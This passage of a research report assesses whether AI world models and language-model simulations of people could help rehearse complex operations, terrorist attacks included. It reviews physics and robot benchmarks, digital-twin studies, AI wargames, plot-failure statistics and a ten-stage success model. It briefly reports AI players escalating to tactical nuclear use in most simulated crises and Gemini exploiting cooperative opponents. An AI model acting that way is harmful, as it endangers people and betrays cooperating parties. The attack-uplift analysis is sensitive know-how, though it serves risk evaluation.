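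Among the eight models, those that produced more realistic videos tended to do slightly worse on physics, but the correlation could easily be due to chance (r = −0.46, p = 0.249). With only eight models, the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive, so the data cannot establish Motamed and colleagues' conclusion that realism and physical understanding are unrelated. The data do show that a model can produce very convincing videos and still get the physics badly wrong.

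In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found faults in the test. Of the 198 videos that models have to predict, 69 had an unclear or wrong written description, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these problems, changed the scoring and tested six newer models. In the table, a score of 100 again represents how closely two real recordings match.

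| Model and developer | Overall score | Where things moved | Where and when things moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | 34.8 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent) | 33.4 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | 32.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos3-Nano (Nvidia) | 29.1 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 26.5 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| P-Video (Pruna AI) | 25.3 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

Every model was better at predicting where things would move than at predicting both where and when. This could be a serious weakness in a training tool, because a learner who practised catching a generated ball might learn to put their hands in roughly the right place, but too early or too late.

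The overall scores aren't comparable with those from 2025, because the scoring changed. But Rädsch and colleagues also ran the original test, where Wan 2.2, starting from a single frame, scored 35.4. In 2025, the best model that started from a single frame scored 22.8. So models have improved, though they are still far less accurate than a second real recording.

A model can also get worse. In a single run in October 2025, Sora 2 scored 40.6 on the corrected recordings, higher than any model in the table. With the same prompts, it scored 16.0 in December and an average of 15.7 in April 2026. Clearer prompts, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised the April score only to 26.5. A test of an online model may therefore be unreliable a few months later, even if the product's name hasn't changed.

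Physics-IQ is strict about matching the real outcome. If a real ball bounces to the left, a model loses points for a plausible bounce to the right. But the test doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved, its clips last only five seconds, and nobody interacts with the scene. A high score would therefore not establish that a simulated world responds correctly to its user, which matters most for practice. Genie 4 may do better than the models in the table, but DeepMind does not report a Physics-IQ score on its page for the model.

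### Faults in simulated roads

*World Models* (2024), a paper on the safety of driving models, describes simulation errors that would matter on a road. In one example, a simulated vehicle seriously broke traffic rules. In others, road scenes included details that looked plausible but could not exist. The paper also found that most generative world models produced scenes that were inconsistent over time.

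Baraldi and colleagues followed this up with a broader study of faults, which they call "pathologies". They used five models to generate driving scenes from a standard set of real recordings, and a sixth to generate 100 scenes of robots handling objects. They sorted the faults into categories so that other researchers could look for the same ones. Of the 17 scene-generating models that the review lists, 14 produced only 32 frames or fewer at a time, just over a second of video at Genie 3's frame rate. Genie 4's one-minute sessions are much longer.

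World models can be useful to engineers despite such faults. Baraldi and colleagues describe Drive-WM, whose developers used generated videos to train a self-driving car's planning software. The software became better at handling situations unlike those in its original training data. But according to a survey of the field, also called *World Models* (2026), it is an open question how much realistic generated scenes improve a car's planning, beyond providing some extra training data.

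### Predicting how real robots will perform

The strongest evidence for world models comes from Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who compared simulated results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They wanted to know whether a world model could replace some of the slow work of testing robot software. They further trained Veo 2, a video generator, on recordings of robots. The resulting model took a picture of the scene and a series of planned arm positions, and generated what the robot's four cameras would record.

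Researchers tested eight versions of the software that controls a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. One task was to put toy grapes into one compartment of a box. In the simulation, the software used each generated picture to choose the robot's next movement, as it would with images from real cameras. Human judges then decided whether each eight-second attempt had succeeded.

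Of the eight versions, those that did better in the simulation also tended to do better in reality, but the simulated success rates were too low. If two versions succeeded 80 and 60 per cent of the time in reality but 45 and 30 per cent in the simulation, an engineer could use the simulation to choose the better version, but not to decide whether it was good enough to use.

The researchers then changed the scenes in ways that the robot software had not encountered in training. They used an AI image editor to add a coloured cloth as a new background, a soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best version of the software, the simulation correctly predicted that soft toys would cause the least trouble, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most.

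To measure errors in this ranking, the researchers compared each type of change with the types that the simulation had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and recorded the largest real difference in success rate. These differences averaged six percentage points, so the simulation mostly confused changes that were about equally difficult. Its predictions were less useful for comparing how different versions handled unfamiliar objects, because all the versions usually failed.

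The simulation also exposed some dangers. A simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and another closed a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot did the same. This is good evidence that a world model can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. But the researchers chose scenes that contained a hazard, and they reported examples rather than how often the predictions were wrong.

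The simulated robots failed more often than the real ones, whereas the error in the driving example made the outcome look better, with the generated car appearing to park neatly after a driver's mistake. The robot result may not hold for someone who tries many approaches in a simulation and keeps those that work there, because the robot software had learned from real demonstrations and had no chance to exploit the simulation's errors. The simulation also reproduced contact between objects poorly, especially small ones, and in one case a new object appeared while the robot was handling another.

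Choromanski and colleagues cite similar results from other groups' 2025 projects, Ctrl-World and WorldGym, in which simulations helped predict how well robots would do on tasks like those in the training data. These experiments did not test whether people would learn anything from practising in the same simulations.

### The real data behind the robot results

Choromanski and colleagues had far more real data than most users of a world model could collect. They started with Veo 2, which had already been trained on a huge collection of ordinary videos, and trained it further on a large set of robot recordings that covered many skills and scenes. The recordings included the positions of the robot's arms, so the model could learn how each movement changed the picture.

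The robot's software also depended on real experience. It had learned from demonstrations that people gave over 12 months by remotely operating a fleet of the same robots. The researchers also needed the 1,600 real trials to find out that the simulation ranked the eight versions well but underestimated their success rates.

Someone who wants to simulate a single, unusual event rarely has comparable data. There may be plenty of video of similar places, but few recordings that link particular actions to their results. A large organisation that has measured many similar events has more data to check a simulation against, so states can probably do this more easily than lone individuals. A company or research group could narrow the gap by releasing a model it had already checked.

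### Could learned models replace physical tests?

Tran argues that world models could reduce the need for physical access, but the robot results from Choromanski and colleagues offer only limited support for this. Their simulation could help engineers choose between versions of one robot's software, but they needed more than 1,600 real trials to show this. They recommend combining large-scale simulation with careful, small-scale tests on real robots.

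Industrial processes pose another difficulty because much of what matters is invisible. For example, a bakery might want to predict whether a new recipe will work without baking it. A model trained on videos of ovens could generate a video of a loaf with a perfect crust, but the cameras never recorded the temperature inside the dough. To predict whether the middle would be cooked, the model would need measurements from inside many loaves, including some that went wrong.

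The bakery would then have to compare the model's predictions with batches it had left out of the training data, because the model might do well on batches it had already seen just by reproducing them. The comparison should include the hottest oven and the wettest dough the bakery expects to use, and report the size of the errors as well as whether the model picked the better recipe. If the bakery bought a different kind of oven, it would need to repeat the comparison.

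Real tests can also correct a simulation that is consistently wrong. Suppose a model simulates 2,000 batches and predicts that 70 per cent will be good. The bakery then bakes 50 of these batches. The model predicted that 68 per cent of the 50 would be good, but 80 per cent were. Adding the 12-point difference to the original prediction gives a better estimate of 82 per cent. This method needs fewer real tests if the model is usually right about which batches will be good. If its predictions for individual batches are no better than chance, the bakery would get a better estimate from the real results alone.

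Checking for rare failures takes much more testing. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one batch in 100 will fail, the bakery would need about 300 real batches without a failure, because a process that failed one per cent of the time would have only a five per cent chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A million simulated batches could not replace the real ones if the model left out the cause of the failure.

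A learned model could therefore reduce physical testing most in a familiar process, where engineers already have good measurements and only want to compare small changes. It would help least with a new process, which has no past results to train the model on or check it against. As Tran expects, data would be scarce, because for many processes the only way to get it is to run the tests. Users could rely on someone else's tests, but only under conditions close to those tested.

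## Can AI predict how people will react?

Most complex operations depend on what bystanders, officials and colleagues do. A surprise party, for example, can fail because a friend mentions it to the guest of honour, a neighbour complains about the noise or the venue's manager locks up early. A model of the physical world can show people walking and talking, but it doesn't generate their decisions. Researchers who want to simulate these decisions mostly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

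### How a language model stands in for a person

Researchers usually give an AI model details about a person, such as their age and job, survey answers or an interview transcript. They then ask it to answer new questions as that person would. To simulate a group, they repeat this with many descriptions or ask the model what share of the group would choose each answer. Some also train the model further on real people's answers, which is called fine-tuning. A simulation of one real person is often called a digital twin.

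Simulated people can also act over time. The characters in *Generative Agents* (2023) lived in a small virtual town, where software stored their memories and planned their days. The researchers asked 100 people to compare how believable the characters' answers were. This was a reasonable test for fictional characters, but a believable answer may not be what a real person would say.

### Averages and individuals

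Suppose 70 of a café's 100 regular customers drink tea and the rest drink coffee. A prediction of 70 teas and 30 coffees is exactly right about the group. Someone who knows nothing about the individual customers can still be right about 70 per cent of them by predicting tea for everyone. If a plan depends on one particular customer, the planner needs to tell the tea drinkers from the coffee drinkers, which is harder.

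### Simulations built from interviews

In the best-known test, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. They repeated the test, games and survey questions two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

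*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) notes that in the original 2024 results, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and published the results as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

| How the survey answers were predicted | Correct answers |
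|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants' data | 75.2% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the 2024 measure, the model with both interview and survey answers would score 92 per cent (72.8 / 79.5). But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent, so much of the model's score requires no knowledge of individuals. The model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, which is more informative. It did predict individuals' answers, although some of this was close to looking them up. People had stated the answer to about one question in ten in their interviews,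 and had given a basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

The same model was worse at predicting people's choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. The interviews and surveys helped the model predict what people said about themselves, but didn't help it predict their choices when money was at stake.

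### A larger study with new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that AI predicted individuals much less well. They built a digital twin, an AI simulation of a specific person, for each of 1,784 people, using the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other matters. In 19 studies, they then put new questions to both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

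The study measured accuracy by how close each answer was to the person's own, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 83 per cent. The twins averaged 74.8 per cent. A model given only demographic details scored 74.6, a model told nothing about the person 73.4, and random answers 62.9. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

They did improve the twins' ability to distinguish between people, but only slightly. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the model given demographic details. If the answers followed a bell curve, a prediction with a correlation of 0.20 would correctly pick the higher scorer of two people about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

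A model's predictions can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it puts the two people in the right order.

Park and colleagues may have got better results partly because they used standard questions about attitudes, many of them related to what people had discussed in the interviews, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar questions. The two groups also calculated correlations differently. According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues compared answers across questions for each person, and a model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with. A newer model is probably not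 the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1.

Other results suggest that twins do best when a question resembles one the person has already answered. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found that twins of finance chiefs could predict each chief's survey answers, and worked best when given that chief's answers to previous surveys. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested personality questionnaires and found that many models' answers stayed close to the population average. GPT-4, an old model, was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

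An attack planner would rarely have hours of candid answers from the people an operation depends on. When the model in Park and colleagues' study had only a general description of a person, it did about as well as predicting the most common answer for everyone.

### Predicting groups

Language models are better at predicting groups, at least in surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether models could predict which way groups' opinions differ. A specially trained model was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 80.9 per cent for the newer Opus 5.5 and 76.8 per cent for a conventional statistical model based on demographics.

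For one set of questions, the study also measured what share of answers would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. It was 4.5 per cent for the specially trained model and 5.6 per cent when every group was assumed to answer like the country as a whole. Groups often give similar answers, so even a crude guess can look accurate.

A simulation can also be right about a group but wrong about the individuals in it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tested AI agents in games where players linked in a network choose whether to cooperate. One model reproduced the overall pattern of cooperation among human players, but not how much individuals varied or how they responded to one another. Such a simulation might be good enough for a city planning for a crowd, but it would be much less useful to the party host, who needs to know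 about one neighbour.

### Too little variety and too much consistency

The errors tend to follow a pattern. The twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues measured this and seven other distortions, three of which appear in the table.

| Distortion | Model given demographic details | Model given interview and survey | Real participants |
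|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, compared with participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of effects in experiments, compared with participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

When simulated reactions vary less than real ones, unusual reactions look rarer than they are. Suppose reactions follow a bell curve and about one person in 44 reacts strongly enough to disrupt a plan. In a simulation with 70% of the real spread, only about one in 470 would, and with 87%, about one in 93.

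The second row shows that simulated people are too consistent in their politics. Real conservatives hold some liberal opinions, and real liberals hold some conservative ones, but this is less true of simulated ones. The third row shows that simulated people typically reacted to changes in an experiment about five to eight times as strongly as real people did. The order of the five experiments by effect size was still much the same (r = 0.92), though five is a very small sample. Like the simulated robots, simulated people may be more useful for comparing options than for estimating how well any of them would work.

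Simulated people are also too rational. On questions with a correct answer, Peng and colleagues' twins tended to show perfect knowledge. Park and colleagues found that richer information didn't reduce the models' excessive rationality in the economic games. Plans often go wrong because someone forgets an instruction, misreads a situation or panics, and a model that imitates well-informed, sensible people will underestimate how often that happens.

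Newer models have not reliably corrected these errors. When given only demographic details, Opus 5.5 gave less varied answers than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Fine-tuning has helped more, with Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model removing a median of 69 per cent of the distortion, compared with 54 per cent for Opus 5.5 when given interviews and surveys. But in the economic games, that model gave the same answer for nearly everyone. One likely reason, according to *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, is that developers train models to follow instructions and satisfy users, not to reproduce the full range of human behaviour.

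### Language models in crisis wargames

Surveys and small games are very different from a real crisis. Wargames are somewhat more like one. Players make decisions in an imaginary conflict, and umpires or software determine the consequences.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game. The study compared how often humans and models chose each of 21 possible actions, and found no significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and nine with GPT-4o. The more advanced models therefore resembled the experts less on this measure. Even GPT-3.5's 16 may overstate the resemblance, because a comparison with only 48 human teams could easily miss a real difference.

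The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". The researchers described every player on some teams as a strict pacifist and every player on others as an aggressive sociopath, but this made no significant difference to what the teams did. These models are now old, and later wargames have used different designs, so it is unclear how much better a 2026 model would do.

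In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries in an imaginary Arctic crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the participants and outside specialists found the AI's moves coherent and often recognisably Russian. But they found it too cautious, and it sometimes kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe attributes some of the caution to the instructions, which penalised escalation. The experts could judge only whether the moves were plausible, because nobody knows what Russia would have done.

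Other games have produced the opposite problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had leading models face each other in simulated nuclear crises. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of those simulations. In League and Dawson's own game, the AI players found ways to avoid war until one side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in other ways, so they can't say what caused the difference. The contrast does show how much the result can depend on the game's design.

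The result may also depend on which company's model is used. *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a game where two players choose whether to cooperate. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so badly hurt their results. Payne saw striking parallels in the simulated nuclear crises, although those used newer models. Someone who asks a model to imitate a certain kind of opponent may be practising partly against the model's own tendencies.

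### How wargaming programmes use AI players

The US military mostly uses AI to support human players. The Air Force first used WarMatrix in a March 2026 wargame with more than 150 participants. *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes the system as a way to speed up analysis while keeping people central to planning and deciding outcomes. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe a Naval War College game with more than 700 participants. The college used modelling and simulation to help decide combat results, and tried out AI tools for analysing the game in progress.

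Some programmes do use AI players. *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (Army Times, 2025) reports that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to open its GenWar Lab in 2026, with AI agents playing staff advisers or enemy leaders. The laboratory's page, *Generative Wargaming*, emphasises better deliberation and more creative conversations, which suggests that the laboratory values the AI mainly for prompting people to think.

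The US Marine Corps planned a tournament from December 2026 to April 2027 in which people play against an AI opponent. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the opponent uses strategic reasoning and game theory, and that a language model only helps players review their decisions afterwards. Because the opponent tries to outmanoeuvre the players, it can give them demanding practice without predicting what any real commander would do.

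Practitioners disagree about how well AI can stand in for human players in wargames. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that professional wargames study how people reach decisions more than who wins, and that a language model lacks the grudges, preferences and forgetfulness that shape human play. *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (Turn Zero, 2026) considers AI a decent, if imperfect, opponent, and sees value in running a scenario thousands of times to see the range of outcomes before any humans play.

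That range is useful for finding possibilities, but it doesn't show how likely they are. If a simulated neighbour complains about parking in 30 of 1,000 runs, the real chance of a complaint isn't necessarily three per cent, because every run shares the model's errors. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning or policy without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. Matlin is concerned partly because a model can determine both what the players attempt and what happens as a result, much like the generated street that showed a badly parked car as well parked.

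Exploring possible problems requires less accuracy than predicting reactions. If a simulation brings up parking, which the party host may never have considered, the host can ask the real neighbour about it. That helps even if the simulated neighbour was nothing like the real one. An attack planner could also notice an overlooked problem this way, but usually couldn't ask the people involved how they would react. The planner also might not need a simulation, since a friend or an ordinary chatbot might spot the problem if asked what could go wrong.

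## Why do complex attacks fail, and how much could rehearsal change that?

Overlooked problems are only one reason plans fail. A good simulation could make a large difference if most attacks failed because the people involved lacked practice, but a much smaller one if most failed because somebody told the police.

### How often plots fail

According to *Countering Terrorism* (2016), a book about US policy, most attempted terrorist attacks fail or are foiled. START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, examined 121 plots from 1993 to 2017 in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017). It called a plot successful if the plotters carried out the violent act they had planned, however many people it harmed. A plot failed if the plotters' own mistake or change of mind stopped it, and was foiled if someone else intervened. One plot could be all three, because its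 parts could end differently.

| Outcome | Plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely successful | 15 | 12% |
| Partly successful, but also partly failed, foiled or both | 10 | 8% |
| Failed without any intervention | 6 | 5% |
| Both failed and foiled | 7 | 6% |
| Foiled only | 83 | 69% |

Only 16 of the 121 plots involved an internal failure, but the authorities stopped most plots before the plotters' competence was tested, so the low count doesn't show that rehearsal had little to improve. Of the 22 plots that nobody foiled, 15 succeeded completely. The foiled plots might have succeeded less often, because the plotters who got caught may have been less capable. Most of the plots involved only one or two people, so they are weak evidence about complex operations.

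START could judge when 114 plots were discovered. Of these, 61 came to light in the earliest phase it tracked, before the plotters had done much that practice could have improved. Surveillance or an informant was the main reason nearly two-thirds of the foiled plots failed.

### What the counts leave out

Success rates vary greatly with what researchers count. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and three failed. Attackers completed nine of the 24 jihadist attacks (38 per cent) but 11 of the 12 left-wing and anarchist ones (92 per cent). The left-wing and anarchist attacks caused no reported casualties, so their high completion rate mostly reflects a different kind of act. Europol also relies on each country's legal classification and reporting. For example, its total for 2023 includes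 70 separatist attacks in France, 26 of which took place in 2021 or 2022.

British figures raise a similar problem. *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that MI5 disrupted eight late-stage plots between July 2021 and November 2022, while three attacks took place. That means three of 11 plots were carried out. But MI5 (2025) counted 19 disrupted late-stage plots between the start of 2020 and October 2025, as well as "many hundreds" of other interventions. Nobody knows how many of those interventions prevented an attack, but if even a tenth did, the share of plots carried out would be much lower.

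All these counts leave out plots that end before anyone notices them. Someone who thinks about an attack for a month and then gives up, or who can't work out how to begin, usually leaves no record. This makes attacks look more successful than they are.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. Dahl (2011) points out in *The Plots that Failed* that some organisations that study US terrorism prosecutions consider the government's claims of foiled plots exaggerated. In START's data, 12 plots that were discovered in the earliest phase continued to the last phase, mostly because undercover officers were involved and had supplied equipment that didn't work. Some of these plots might not have progressed without the officers.

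An evaluator can't simply take a baseline failure rate for complex attacks from a public dataset, because the dataset may omit plots that were abandoned unnoticed and include plots that were never serious. Suppose a dataset contains 20 successful plots and 80 foiled ones, a failure rate of 80 per cent. If another 100 plots were abandoned unnoticed, the true rate is 90 per cent. If half of the foiled plots were never serious and are excluded, it is 67 per cent.

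Researchers know even less about how successful plots differ from unsuccessful ones. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) noted that few studies had compared the two quantitatively.

### Which causes of failure could practice affect?

START's categories separate intervention from internal failure, but finer categories make it easier to see what practice could change. The table applies a finer set to a surprise party, which can go wrong for the same broad reasons.

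| Cause of failure | At a surprise party | What practice could change in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The guest of honour finds out | Little directly, though practised people may make fewer mistakes that others notice |
| Lack of materials or skill | Nobody can get hold of a cake, or bake one | Skill, but not the supply of materials |
| Errors in execution | The host turns on the lights too early | Potentially a lot, if the practice transfers |
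| Poor coordination | Half the guests wait at the wrong entrance | Something, if the whole group practises together |
| Withdrawal | The host decides the party is a bad idea | It could make withdrawal more or less likely |

The public data don't show how many attacks fail for each of these reasons. START's category of failed plots, for example, combines mistakes with changes of mind. A plot can also fail for several reasons, and the last may not be the most important. If the host of a surprise party forgets to hide the invitations and the guest of honour finds them, the party fails because of the discovery, which resulted from the host's mistake.

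It is especially hard to predict how rehearsal would affect whether planners withdraw. Simulated success could make one planner overconfident and more willing to go ahead, while another may discover how much could go wrong and give up.

### Why instructions are not enough

Some of the best evidence on missing skill comes from research on tacit knowledge. Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) challenged the belief that terrorists could train online instead of gaining practical experience. Kenney distinguished techne, the technical knowledge a manual can convey, from mētis, which is largely tacit. The internet spread techne well but not mētis.

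*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney's article for the National Institute of Justice, the US Department of Justice's research agency, draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. Kenney found that practical knowledge is often local. Militants who had fought in wars abroad frequently lacked the everyday knowledge they needed in Western cities. Police officers have their own local knowledge, which can help them notice when something is wrong.

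The article also describes a dilemma. Militants need practice to become competent, but practising exposes them to surveillance. If they practise less to avoid it, they make more mistakes, which police can also detect. Lack of skill can therefore lead to detection, so some of the plots that START recorded as foiled may have failed because the plotters lacked practice.

A simulation might ease this dilemma by letting people repeat a task without doing it in public, but it would have to teach them the right local knowledge. Someone who practised in one of Google's generated versions of real places could learn details that the real place doesn't have, because only the starting point follows photographs.

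Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, makes a broader argument about tacit knowledge in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet weapons facility whose staff couldn't make a product even with detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed it. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took three more years. Both sites belonged to the same state programme, had trained staff and didn't need to hide from their own government.

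Some of the missing knowledge is held by individuals, who may not know they have it. A baker, for example, might adjust the dough by touch and not think to mention it in the recipe. Other knowledge is held by a team and tends to be lost when the team breaks up. A group that practised together in a simulation might develop some of this shared knowledge, but a person practising with AI colleagues would have no team to share it with.

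Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that novices can't recognise errors in AI-generated guidance, while experts can but still have to test it. Secrecy makes learning even harder, because covert programmes tend to be organised in ways that stop people learning from one another. These difficulties undermine the idea that AI could simply replace experience, though the examples come from unusually difficult projects and may not apply to simpler ones.

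Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, concludes that bioweapons programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however much their sponsors invest. But a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't always stop them. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, which discusses the book, note that the Soviet programme produced weapons in very large quantities despite its inefficiencies. They also ask whether the book's argument will hold for newer technologies, and when tacit knowledge is needed. Both questions also apply to practising with generated scenes.

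### What past rehearsals can show

Military history offers mixed evidence on whether rehearsal works. US forces rehearsed for the 2011 raid in which they killed Osama bin Laden. They also rehearsed intensively for the 1970 raid on Son Tay, a prison camp in North Vietnam where they hoped to free American prisoners. The raiders reached the camp and returned without losing anyone, but North Vietnam had moved the prisoners months earlier.

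Cases like these can't show how much difference rehearsal made, because nobody knows how the same forces would have done without it. Commanders also don't choose at random which operations to rehearse. They may rehearse most when an operation is difficult, which would make rehearsal look less useful than it is, or when they have plenty of time and money, which would make it look more useful.

Larger samples of attacks have the same weakness. *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010* (Jordan, 2012) recorded for 85 incidents whether the people involved had stayed in training camps and how far each attack got. Even if those with camp training had succeeded more often, the reason could be more money, better contacts or stronger motivation rather than the training.

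*Understanding Why Terrorist Operations Succeed or Fail*, a report by the US research organisation RAND, argues that the outcome depends on how well the group's capabilities match the operation's requirements and the security measures it faces. Rehearsal improves only the group's capabilities, and only for the requirements and security measures that the rehearsal reproduces, so a group could become very good at carrying out a plan that no longer suits the situation.

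### A model with ten stages

A simple model can show how much better practice at individual stages might affect a whole operation. Suppose an operation has ten stages, all of which have to succeed, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at another. If p₁ is the chance of success at the first stage, p₂ at the second and so on, then:

Chance of overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

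If each of the ten stages has an 80 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 per cent. The table shows how the overall chance changes if practice raises the chance at some or all of the stages to 90 per cent.

| Stages improved | Calculation | Overall success | Overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8¹⁰ | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Four | 0.9⁴ × 0.8⁶ | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| All ten | 0.9¹⁰ | 34.9% | 65.1% |

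Improving four stages makes success 1.6 times as likely, but the failure rate falls only from 89 to 83 per cent. Evaluators should give both figures. Readers who see only the first may think the operation now has good prospects, while the second alone makes the change look trivial, even though 100 attempts would produce about 17 successes instead of 11.

The figures are invented, and 10.7 per cent is only coincidentally close to the 12 per cent of START's plots that succeeded completely. Assuming that practice would halve the risk of failure at a stage is also generous. The best flight and surgical training has achieved more than that on some measures, but it had instructors, accurate feedback and simulators that experts had checked.

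### When the assumptions don't hold

The stages of a real operation aren't independent, because someone who is careful at one stage is likely to be careful at the next. Suppose half of all planners have a 90 per cent chance of success at each of ten stages and the other half have a 70 per cent chance. The average is still 80 per cent, but 18.8 per cent of attempts succeed, compared with 10.7 per cent if every planner had an 80 per cent chance at each stage. The more capable planners succeed 34.9 per cent of the time and the others 2.8 per cent.

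If practice again halves the risk of failure at four stages, the less capable planners' overall chance of success rises from 2.8 to 6.1 per cent, and the capable planners' from 34.9 to 43.3 per cent. The less capable planners have the larger relative gain, because their chance more than doubles while the capable planners' rises by about a quarter, but the capable planners gain more percentage points (8.4 against 3.3). Which group simulations appear to help most can therefore depend on whether an evaluator reports ratios or percentage points.

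Some stages can't be practised, because they depend on chance, other people's decisions or materials the planner doesn't have. If only four of the original ten stages can be practised, even perfect performance at those four would raise overall success to just 26.2 per cent (0.8⁶). And if one stage that practice can't improve has a 10 per cent chance of success, the overall chance can't exceed 10 per cent, however well the other stages go.

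Practice can also make people worse at things they didn't practise. Suppose rehearsal raises four stages to 90 per cent, but false confidence makes the planner careless at two others, which fall from 80 to 70 per cent. Overall success is then 13.2 per cent, and more than half of the gain from rehearsal is lost. If the two stages fall to 60 per cent, overall success is 9.7 per cent, and the planner would have done better without rehearsing.

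Finally, preparation takes time, during which a planner may talk to someone, leave evidence or lose interest, and the real situation may change. If rehearsal raises the chance of success from 10.7 to 17.2 per cent but adds a 10 per cent risk that the operation ends before it begins, the overall chance is 15.5 per cent. An added risk of about 38 per cent would cancel the benefit. This calculation assumes that the planner would not otherwise have practised. A simulation that replaces practice in public could reduce the risk of detection, as Kenney's dilemma suggests.

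These complications don't all favour the defender, and no one has measured how large they would be for a real simulation. The model is mainly useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Its estimate changes from harmful to helpful when the figures for two stages change by ten points, so it is too imprecise to support a confident claim either way.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

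The ten-stage model follows one kind of planner at a time. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask which kind is most likely to be responsible if a deliberate biological attack succeeds. Their model also has a chain of independent steps, but the chance of success at each step depends on the planner's power, roughly its resources and ability. That chance rises with power, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches certainty. They assume that weak planners are very common and powerful ones very rare.

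They find that a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps in the attack falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. In it, 1,000 weak actors each have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and every actor makes one attempt.

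| Situation | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
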